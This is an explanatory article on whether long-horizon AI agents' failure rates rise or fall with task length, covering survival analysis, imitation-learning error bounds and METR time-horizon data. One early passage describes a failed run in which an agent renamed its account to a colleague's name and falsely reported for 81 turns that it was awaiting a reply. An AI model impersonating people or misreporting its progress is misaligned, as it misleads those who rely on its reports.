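# Compounding errors and falling failure rates in long-horizon AI agents

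## What does it mean for an agent's failure rate to rise or fall?

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or searching the web, and uses the results to decide what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Two lines of work seem to disagree about what happens to such an agent as its tasks get longer. In the theory of imitation learning, which studies systems that learn by copying an expert, one mistake can lead the agent into situations that its training data did not cover, where it makes more mistakes. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. In measurements of AI agents, however, success rates fall as tasks get longer, but more slowly than they would if the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work. Some analysts take this as a sign that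 an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets.

The theory and the measurements may not conflict, because "failure rate" can refer to several quantities and it isn't obvious that both concern the same one.

### What happens in a run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that builds the model's input, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. At each step, the harness gives the model the context, a text containing the instructions and a record of the run so far. The model writes an action, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the context. Unless the harness trims or summarises the context, it grows with every step, and the model keeps reading its own earlier output, including any mistakes. The run ends when the agent stops or reaches a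 limit on time or on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Wang and colleagues describe a failed run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended before the agent had copied anything.

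In this run, renaming the account and sending the message to the wrong person were both mistakes, but neither made the task impossible. At any of those 81 turns, the agent could have noticed and written to the real Turner. A *mistake* is a wrong action or belief at some step. A *repaired* mistake is one that the agent undoes or works around before the run ends. A *failure* is a run that ends without meeting the task's test of success. Wang and colleagues add that some acts, such as leaking private data, are safety failures whatever the final answer, but the success rates in this debate measure only completion.

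An agent could make more mistakes per step late in a run and still fail less often if it also repairs more of them. Most of the data in this debate come from benchmarks that check only the final result, so there is no record of when a failed run became unrecoverable.

### Survival and hazard

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its basic object is the *survival curve*, S(t), the probability of reaching length t without failing. For agents, the usual stand-in is the success rate on tasks of length t.

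The *hazard* is the chance that a run fails in the next step or minute, given that it hasn't failed so far. Suppose 1,000 runs start, 100 fail in the first ten minutes and 90 fail in the next ten. Fewer runs failed in the second period, but only 900 were left, so the hazard was 10% in both periods. If 60 had failed instead of 90, the hazard would have fallen to 6.7%.

If h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards at successive steps, the probability of surviving N steps is the product

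S(N) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N).

When length is continuous, the hazard is h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which survival drops relative to its current level. Adding up the hazard from the start to t gives the *cumulative hazard*, H(t) = −ln S(t). This scale is convenient because risks add on it, whereas probabilities multiply. A success rate of 50% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.69, and a success rate of 25% to 1.39, exactly twice as much. The hazard is constant if the cumulative hazard grows in proportion to length, and falling if that growth slows.

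In the simplest model, a task has N necessary steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is p^N. When p = 0.99, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps and is 37% at 100 steps. When p = 0.999, it falls below one half at 693 steps.

People sometimes call this "compounding error", but the term is misleading here because one mistake in the p^N model doesn't raise the chance or severity of later ones. The hazard stays at 1% from the first step to the hundredth, yet success still becomes very unlikely on long tasks. A success rate that falls with task length is therefore no evidence of a rising hazard, because any hazard above zero makes longer tasks less likely to succeed.

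The model also treats every mistake as fatal. If the agent repaired a random half of its mistakes, the chance of a fatal one would be 0.5% per step, and the success rate would drop below 50% at 139 steps instead of 69. Wang and colleagues treat p^N only as a baseline because recovery and dependence between steps can push the true success rate well above or below it.

### The exponential and Weibull curves

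The continuous version of p^N is the exponential curve, which has the same hazard at every length. It has a *half-life*, a fixed increase in task length that halves the success rate. Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025) proposed that this curve roughly describes AI agents. It used data from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and reports each agent's *50% time horizon*. This is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the agent's fitted success rate is 50%. If the hazard is constant, the 50% time horizon is the half-life.

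An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long, or some 52 seconds. Ord argues that success falls this way because a longer task consists of more subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. The exponential curve is also memoryless, so an agent that has worked for three hours without failing is as likely to get through the next hour as one that has just begun. Ord remarks that this would be a surprising property in something that reasons.

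To let the hazard change, one needs at least one more parameter. The *Weibull* curve is the standard next choice:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the scale and k the shape. The cumulative hazard is (t/s)^k, and the hazard is proportional to t^(k−1). The hazard therefore falls as t increases when k is below 1, stays constant when k = 1 (the exponential curve again) and rises when k is above 1. The table compares three agents that all have a 50% time horizon of one hour.

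| Shape k | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours | Hazard when length doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 74% | 50% | 20% | falls by 24% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 6% | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 92% | 50% | 0.4% | rises by 41% |

With the 50% horizon fixed at one hour, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds on 20% of four-hour tasks, against 6% for an agent with k = 1. But it does worse on everything shorter than an hour, and its 99% horizon is about three seconds. A lower k is therefore neither clearly better nor clearly worse when the 50% horizon is fixed, as Ord points out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A falling hazard means that the risk of failing at any moment is highest near the start, but the total risk over the task may be large or small.

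### Three meanings of "falling"

The claim that agents' failure rates are falling may mean that newer models fail less than older ones at a given task length, which hardly anyone disputes. METR's best 50% time horizon in Ord's 2025 essay was 59 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, added in August 2025. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Progress of this kind is compatible with any shape of curve. On a Weibull curve, dividing the hazard by c at every length multiplies every horizon by c^(1/k), whether the horizon is for 50% or 99% success. Halving the hazard doubles all the horizons when k is 1 and multiplies them by about 3.2 when k is 0.6. (Ord gives the factor as c for any curve, which is right only if the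 hazard is constant.) This change increases s but leaves k the same, so a new model could have a far lower hazard than its predecessor and still have one that rises steeply with length.

The phrase can also mean that one agent's risk per minute is lower on longer tasks. In the first row of the table, the agent succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The cumulative hazard is 0.69 for the short tasks and 1.61 for the long ones, or 0.69 and 0.40 per hour of work. The agent fails more often on the long tasks, but less often than it would if its hazard per hour were the same as on the short ones. A survival curve fitted to benchmark results describes this comparison across tasks.

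A falling failure rate can also mean that risk drops as a single run proceeds. This risk is the *within-task hazard*. In a thousand runs of the same four-hour task, the hazard is falling if the share of runs still on course that go wrong in the next hour shrinks from hour to hour. Measuring this directly requires observations from inside the runs, which final scores don't include.

Imitation learning theory describes what happens within a run, while the benchmark curves compare different tasks. The two seem to contradict each other when someone takes a failure rate that falls across tasks as evidence that it also falls within them. Ord's follow-up essay of February 2026 makes this inference explicitly. It discusses Weibull fits to METR's data in which the shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, and concludes that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

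Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that this reading confuses changes in the hazard during a task with differences between tasks. The objection looks right, because the success rates at one hour and four hours come from different tasks. Treating them as two points in one run requires assuming that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a whole one-hour task, which Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*. This could easily be false, since a long project may begin with a design choice that a short one doesn't require, or with an hour of routine setup. Even where the assumption holds, some tasks may be harder than others of the same length, which can change the shape of the curve even if the hazard stays constant during each run.

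The distinction also affects how to supervise an agent. If the within-task hazard really falls, a supervisor should check the agent early and can relax once the task is well under way. If the hazard is constant or rising, three hours without a failure is no reason to stop watching in the fourth.

### Per minute of what?

A hazard is a risk per unit of something, and for agents that unit could be one of several things. METR uses the time a task takes humans. For most tasks, METR explains that it pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. This measure is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on which agent attempts the task. An agent's own running time is typically several times shorter than a person's on the tasks it completes, largely because it takes fewer actions.

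METR also restricts what counts as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could split them up. For METR, a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

Steps and tokens are closer to what the agent does, and steps are the natural unit for a theory of successive decisions. But both depend on how the run goes. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. In a plot of failures against steps taken, long runs would then look more prone to failure partly because earlier failures had lengthened them. Steps also differ in their effects. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions, of which two changed anything outside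 itself.

Whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls can depend on the unit used to measure task length. An agent that fails with probability 1% at every step has a constant hazard per step. If a task that takes a person one hour takes the agent 69 steps, and a four-hour task takes it 138, it succeeds on 50% of the short tasks and 25% of the long ones. The number of steps might only double because much of the person's extra time goes into reading and typing that the agent does in a single step. In human time, the cumulative hazard doubles while the task length quadruples, which is a Weibull curve with k = 0.5 and a steeply falling hazard. More generally, if the number of steps grows as human time to the power a, a constant hazard per step looks like a Weibull curve with shape k = a in human time.

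There is some evidence that a task's difficulty for an AI does rise unevenly with human time in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fitted relation was close to linear over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person many times longer is hardly any harder for the AI, so success barely drops and the hazard per human minute implied by the curve is close to zero.

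## What does imitation learning theory predict, and under what conditions?

In imitation learning theory, a task's length is the number of decisions the agent makes. The standard example is driving. A person drives while a camera films the road, and a learning algorithm fits a *policy* (a rule that picks an action in each situation, or *state*) to the recorded pairs of image and steering angle. This method is called behaviour cloning, and it is ordinary supervised learning on an expert's actions.

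*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes an example from a racing video game. A linear policy predicted a person's steering about as well on images held back from training as on the training images. When the policy drove the car, it failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra training data fixed this. Each small steering error moved the car away from the middle of the road, where the person had nearly always driven. Few training images came from there, so the policy was more likely to make another error, which took the car further out.

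### Where the square comes from

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a limit on how much compounding errors can add to a policy's cost. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the theorem. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert with probability e, on average over the states that the *expert* visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then over T steps, the policy costs at most T²e more than the expert.

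If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, a short argument bounds the chance that the learner has made a mistake by step t. If the learner and the expert start from the same state and face the same random events, their runs are identical until the learner first picks a different action. Until then, the learner is in states of the kind it trained on, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step i is at most e_i, its error rate on the expert's states at that step. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is therefore at most the sum e₁ + … + e_t, which equals te if the error rate is e at every step.

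After its first mistake, the learner may be in states the expert never visited, where the training error does not measure its behavior. The worst-case analysis therefore assumes a cost of 1 at every step from then on. If the error rate is e at every step, the expected extra cost at step t is at most te, and the sum over all steps is at most e(1 + 2 + … + T), or about T²e/2. The bound doubles to T²e when error rates can differ between steps. An average of e over T steps allows an error rate of Te at the first step and zero afterwards. The learner then makes a mistake at the first step with probability Te and, if it does, incurs a cost of 1 at all T steps, so the expected extra cost is exactly T²e.

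With an error rate e of 1% and T = 100 steps, a learner that corrects every mistake immediately makes one mistake on average. For a learner that never recovers, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the expected number of bad steps as a sum over when the first mistake happens. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1), and it spoils that step and the T − t steps that follow. With the same e and T, this gives about 37 bad steps on average. The table shows other lengths, all with e = 0.01.

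| Steps T | Bad steps if every mistake is repaired at once | Bad steps if none ever is | Bound T²e | Runs with a mistake by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 11 | 25 | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 2 | 114 | 400 | 87% |

The growth is close to quadratic only while T is well below 1/e, which is 100 steps here. Going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the number of bad steps by 3.7, and going from 100 to 200 multiplies it by 3.1. Beyond 200 steps, most runs have gone wrong, and each extra step adds nearly one bad step. By 100 steps the bound is as large as the number of steps, so it no longer rules anything out.

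Quadratic growth doesn't require that the learner stay lost for ever. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2,

which is about 29 for the same 1% and 100 steps. The formula matches a process in which each slip flips the output between right and wrong, so a second slip accidentally cancels the first. In the long run half the outputs are wrong instead of all of them, but for small e the growth is still of order T²e.

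### What this implies for the hazard

The theorem limits the expected cost of a whole run but does not determine how the hazard changes from step to step. In the no-repair case, the hazard of a *first* mistake is 1% at every step. The share of runs that have left the expert's path rises from 1% after the first step to 63% after the hundredth, so the average number of bad actions per step climbs steeply even though the hazard of a first mistake stays constant.

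If one mistake is enough to fail the task, the probability of success is (1 − e)^T, which is the p^N model with p = 1 − e. Compounding doesn't lower this probability further, because the run has already failed at the first mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final result gives a zero both to an agent that made one fatal mistake and to one that made forty.

When a mistake doesn't end the run immediately, compounding can raise the hazard early in the run, but the hazard may then level off. Suppose an agent drifts off course with probability 1% per step and never gets back. It cannot fail while on course, but it fails with probability 5% per step once off course. The hazard is zero at the first step, 0.4% after ten steps and 0.9% after fifty, and then levels off just below 1%. This happens because runs that have drifted fail sooner, so about four in five of the surviving runs are still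 on course.

A falling hazard is also compatible with the theorem. In the case that reaches the full T²e, the learner can make a first mistake only on the first step, so the hazard of a first mistake is Te there and zero afterward. The total loss is so high because an early mistake can affect the most steps. A Weibull shape k below 1 would therefore not refute Ross and Bagnell's theorem, even if it described single runs, nor would a shape above 1 confirm it.

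### The argument that autoregressive models must diverge

A popular argument about language models looks similar but makes a different claim. An *autoregressive* model writes one token at a time, using each token as input for the next. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) let e be the probability that any one token leads outside the set of correct answers. An answer of T tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^T, which shrinks exponentially as T grows. LeCun concluded that autoregressive LLMs are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix this.

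This is the p^N model with tokens as the steps, so a mistake doesn't make later mistakes more likely. The exponential doesn't contradict the quadratic term in Ross and Bagnell's theorem, because it gives the probability that a run contains no mistakes, while the theorem concerns the expected number of mistakes.

LeCun has openly stated his main assumption, that errors are independent. The version of his slide in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the words "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun also acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that this is a strong assumption, and Fridman asked whether generation might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and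 lists the assumptions it needs: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable.

If leaving the set of correct answers means writing anything false, then (1 − e)^T is the probability that a text contains no errors. By that definition, a model that makes a mistake in the third line of a calculation and corrects it in the fifth has left the set, even though its answer is right. The probability of an error-free text is therefore the wrong measure for most purposes.

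The phrase could instead mean writing a token after which no continuation can lead to a correct answer. Errors are then unrecoverable by definition, and e is the hazard. But this reading requires a constant hazard, which is what is in dispute. If the hazard started at 1% per token and halved every 100 tokens, the success rate would level off at about 23% rather than approach zero. When a model can write "that was wrong" and start again, hardly any token before the last one is fatal.

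Miranda proposes to test the question by fitting two models to success rates at different lengths. One is the formula above. The other is a chain with two states, on track and off track, and some probability of getting back on track at each step. The chain suits a system with a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean, which rejects a wrong step so that the model can try again. For example, if each step has a 1% chance of going off track and a 20% chance of getting back, the system is on track about 95% of the time at any late step. An answer that depends only on the final state therefore does not keep getting worse as the output gets longer. Miranda gives no results yet.

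One participant in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. The participant accepts that generated text can drift out of the training distribution but denies that it must then be incoherent or false. This seems right, since a text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be true. The objection also applies to Ross and Bagnell's theorem, which assumes the maximum loss at every off-distribution step because nothing guarantees better, but how a trained model behaves there is an empirical question.

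These replies refute the claim that autoregressive models *must* diverge, but they don't show that the hazard falls. A model with a constant hazard of 0.007% per token would get about half of its 10,000-token answers right, so good long outputs are also consistent with a very small constant hazard.

### What one wrong action costs

Ross and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which a number u replaces one of the two factors of T. Here u is the largest extra cost, compared with the expert acting throughout, that a single wrong action can cause in any state the learner visits if the expert then takes over for the rest of the run. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability e on the states that *the learner itself* visits, its total extra cost is at most uTe.

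The proof starts from a run in which the expert makes every decision, and the learner then takes control of one more step at a time. Each of the T changes adds at most u, and only if the learner and the expert disagree at that step, which happens with probability e on average.

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, a property called *recoverability*, u is a small constant and the cost grows in proportion to task length. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and uTe becomes T²e again. Bagnell similarly argues that the T in the original theorem is best read as an effective horizon, meaning how long any one mistake can go on doing damage, rather than as the number of decisions.

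A recoverable task does not by itself guarantee the linear bound. In the racing game, a person who takes the wheel near the verge can usually steer back, but the cloned policy drove off the track because its training data contained few examples of such recoveries. The theorem accounts for this because e is now measured on the states the learner itself reaches, where behaviour cloning guarantees nothing. The linear bound therefore requires both a task that allows recovery and a learner that still acts well after a mistake. Algorithms such as DAgger aim to meet the second requirement by asking the expert to label the states the learner reaches.

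*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) relates the two error rates through a number, C. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on its own states is at most Ce. Putting this into the second theorem gives an extra cost of at most TCue for plain behaviour cloning, or T²e if that is smaller. For 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.1%, a C of 5 and a u of 3, the bound is 15, compared with 1,000 from the quadratic theorem.

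With this number they divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited data throughout:

- In the easy regime, the learner's class of policies contains the expert's. Enough data drives e to zero, so no errors are left to compound.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally, so C is finite. Behaviour cloning has the TCue bound. With a simulator, the learner can also correct for the difference between its own states and the expert's, which removes C without any new help from the expert.
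- In the hard regime, the class does not contain the expert's policy and some states that the learner can reach never occur in the expert's runs. C is infinite, and in the worst case the quadratic cost is unavoidable unless the learner can consult the expert.

(Their restatement of the quadratic theorem measures e on the learner's own states. It has to be the expert's states, as in the original. If one counts mistakes on the learner's own states, the expected total is Te by definition.)

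The benchmarks that imitation learning researchers commonly used were in the easy regime, where plain behaviour cloning did very well. Spencer and colleagues expect many real problems to fall in the middle regime. Their main example is a car that learns to brake. In the recordings, the best predictor of whether the driver is braking now is whether the driver was braking a moment ago. A policy that relies on this cue scores well on held-out data, but once it brakes by mistake, the same cue leads it to keep braking.

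### When no learner can avoid the square

An upper bound doesn't prove that quadratic growth occurs. Ross and Bagnell gave an example that reaches the bound, but they assumed a policy that errs with probability e. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that actual behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly on that example after seeing a single expert run, so it would perform as well as the expert.

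They prove something stronger. For every learning algorithm, there is a task on which its expected loss is at least of order

T² × (number of states) / (number of demonstrations).

This bound holds even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do. When the expert is deterministic, behaviour cloning matches the bound up to a constant factor, so no method, including DAgger, can improve on it by more than that factor in the worst case. This is consistent with the linear bound for learners that consult the expert, because the linear bound requires a small u, and the worst case includes tasks where one wrong move can ruin the rest of the run.

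The proof that loss must grow as T^2 rests on two strong assumptions. The setting is *tabular*, meaning that what the learner learns about one state tells it nothing about another, and the learner doesn't know where its actions will lead. It can therefore only guess in a state that no demonstration covered, and the proof uses a task in which bad guesses lead to large losses. When Rajaraman and colleagues give the learner the environment's transition rules, they find an algorithm whose loss grows only as T^(3/2), with the same dependence on states and demonstrations. Quadratic growth is thus unavoidable for a learner that can neither generalise nor predict the effects of its actions. A language model can generalise, since it can draw on thousands of similar error messages when it meets one it has never seen.

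### When length doesn't matter at all

In 2024 Foster and colleagues proved a contrary result, which *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates for language models. A language model trains by minimising the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual next token. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these probabilities, so the losses sum to the negative logarithm of the sequence's probability. Training on next tokens with this loss is therefore the same as fitting the distribution of complete sequences by maximum likelihood, and standard theorems about maximum likelihood apply to complete runs without a step-by-step analysis.

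The theorem uses the Hellinger distance D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the learner chooses among M candidate models, one of which is the expert, and trains on n independent expert runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/n.

T does not appear in this bound. On any score between 0 and 1 for a complete run, such as pass or fail, the learner's average is at most D below the expert's. If ln(M/δ) is 1,000 and there are a million expert runs, D is at most 0.045, so the learner's success rate is within 4.5 percentage points of the expert's, whether the runs have ten steps or ten thousand.

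This is consistent with the quadratic theorem because the two results hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step, so a longer run contains more mistakes. Foster and colleagues fix the number of complete demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from, and in this setting the extra examples offset the extra chances to go wrong. The bound also stays independent of length only if M doesn't grow with T. A learner that needed a separate rule for every step would violate this condition, because it would have far more candidates to choose from on long tasks. Language models meet the condition because they use the same weights at every step.

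The more doubtful condition is that the model class includes the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't, which they call *misspecification*. They constructed cases in which the best model in the class is within a distance ε of the expert, but next-token training, even with infinite data, settles on a model whose squared distance from the expert is of order ε²T, where T is the number of steps. If ε is 0.01, the best model stays within 0.01 of the expert at every length, but the trained model's squared distance is of order 0.1 at 1,000 steps and of order 1, about as bad as possible, at 10,000.

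Changing the loss helps only up to a point, because any objective that adds up a separate loss for each token provably loses a factor proportional to T in the worst case. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, and a different kind of estimator does so, but the optimisation it requires is impractical to run. For a simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can do much better under a standard cryptographic assumption.

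### When errors grow exponentially

The theorems so far assume that the learner matches the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is possible when the actions are words or chess moves, but a learner choosing a steering angle or a motor torque is always slightly off. Its performance then depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, an initial error of 0.001 would become about 14 after 100 steps.

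Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can compound exponentially even in stable systems, where any disturbance dies away exponentially if left alone, and not just in unstable ones, such as a pole balanced on a hand. Their result covers smooth, deterministic experts and learners whose policies are also smooth and deterministic, apart from noise that doesn't depend on the state. For some such problems, any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations produces a learner whose error when it acts is larger than the achievable error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T.

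The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish from the demonstrations, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either expert. Any smooth policy that matches the demonstrations makes one of the two systems unstable, and small errors then grow exponentially.

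The proof doesn't cover policies that commit to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) or policies whose randomness depends on the state in complicated ways, such as the diffusion models that many robots now use. In simulations on the difficult system, plain behaviour cloning accumulated large errors, a diffusion policy did better, and adding action chunking improved it further. Plain behaviour cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from demonstrations can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

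### Which conditions an LLM agent meets

An agent that edits code or searches the web chooses among discrete tokens, so the exponential result does not apply to it. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast their result with the discrete case, where errors compound at most polynomially in the number of steps. The exponential result could apply to an agent that controls a robot arm.

Agents also have the shared weights and log loss that the horizon-independent bound requires, at least insofar as they learn by imitation. They are much less likely to be able to represent the expert's policy, which the bound also requires. Rohatgi and colleagues mention models too small for the distribution they are learning, weak models trained on the output of stronger ones, and experts who acted on information the learner doesn't get. The last must be common in recordings of human work. A programmer may fix a bug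 in one try because of something a colleague said at lunch, but the recording the model learns from contains only a confident edit with no visible reason for it.

A car that steers back to the middle of the road returns to the same state as before, but a language model's state is its whole context, including the record of its mistake. Strictly speaking, the agent never returns to the states of an expert who made no mistake, unless the harness removes that record. Spencer and colleagues' number C then depends heavily on the training data. If every demonstration is flawless, the data has no contexts that contain an error. Demonstrations that include mistakes and their repair add such contexts. The agent's own words can also act like the brake signal in the driving example, if it treats an earlier wrong statement as evidence. No theorem determines how much LLMs do this, so it has to be measured.

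But agents get feedback that a cloned driver lacks. A failed test or an error message often lets the agent notice a mistake within a step or two, and usually gives some clue about how to fix it. This feedback makes repair more likely, though it doesn't change how much damage an unrepaired mistake does.

How easily an agent can recover from a mistake depends on the action. Under version control, a bad edit takes a few steps to reverse, but a message sent to a customer or the deletion of a database with no backup may be impossible to undo. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentRewind* that early errors can spread through both the agent's context and its environment, and that later actions may not easily reverse them. Their system saves matching checkpoints of the two, so that an agent can return to an earlier point and continue with what it learned from the failed attempt. In the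 theory's terms, this lowers u for effects that stay inside the environment the system controls. It also addresses the transcript problem, because the restored context predates the mistake.

The agent that waited 81 turns for Alex Turner did not need such a system, since its mistake, as measured by u, set it back only a step or two. It failed the other requirement, which is to act sensibly after its own error. For agents like this one, the theory allows a cost anywhere between linear and quadratic, depending on how they act after a mistake. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) still consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict these agents' reliability.

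## Do measured failure rates fall as tasks get longer?

The claim that an agent's hazard falls as tasks get longer rests mainly on METR's data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method used to produce these data.

### How METR gets from tasks to a horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Of these, 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and 5 from RE-Bench, a set of harder problems in AI research engineering. The other 66 are short software tasks. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take 20 to 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

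About four people typically make a timed attempt at each task. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead. Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 METR note that METR ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Counting a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours would increase the measured task lengths.

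METR then runs each agent about six times on every task, and reviewers check the runs that look like cheating. Finally, it fits a curve for each agent separately:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t, also called a log-logistic curve. When β = 1, doubling the length halves the odds of success, so the success rate is 80% at a quarter of the horizon, 50% at the horizon and 20% at four times the horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long, so its β was almost exactly 1.

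On long enough tasks, this curve's hazard falls whatever the value of β. With β = 1 the hazard is 1/(h + t), which is half its starting value at the 50% horizon and a fifth at four times that horizon. With β above 1 it rises before it falls. Because the formula guarantees this eventual fall, METR's fits can't show that the hazard falls on long tasks. Testing the claim requires a curve whose hazard can also be constant.

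### Current horizons and a suite that is running out

Kwa and colleagues found that the best 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. When METR moved to its current, larger suite in January 2026, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days. Progress has since been much faster. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

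METR needed harder tasks because the best agents were passing most of the old ones. As of March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An agent's horizon can be estimated precisely only if the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of it. The suite had few tasks beyond Opus 4.6's horizon, so details elsewhere in the data strongly affected the estimate.

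In a March 2026 review of its modelling assumptions, METR changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record is strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A steep log-logistic curve gives very short tasks a success rate of nearly 100%, which makes even a few failures on them extremely improbable. The fitting procedure accommodates such failures by flattening the entire curve, and a flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length and to 50% at a longer one.

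Other choices had effects of similar size. Until March 2026, METR's code mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, and removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed RE-Bench's five problems, on which the model did very well.

The growth rate is much less sensitive. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. Multiplying all the human times by the same factor would only rescale the horizontal axis and leave the Weibull shape k unchanged. But k depends on the slope of the curve, which a saturated suite measures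 badly.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

In his May 2025 essay, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents. Overall, they fitted about as well as the log-logistic curves, though better for some agents and worse for others, and they used one free parameter instead of two. Ord judged this from the plots and called for a formal comparison. He also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, which he considered close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 expected under a constant hazard. On a Weibull curve, however, a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a k of about 0.83, which would mean a falling hazard.

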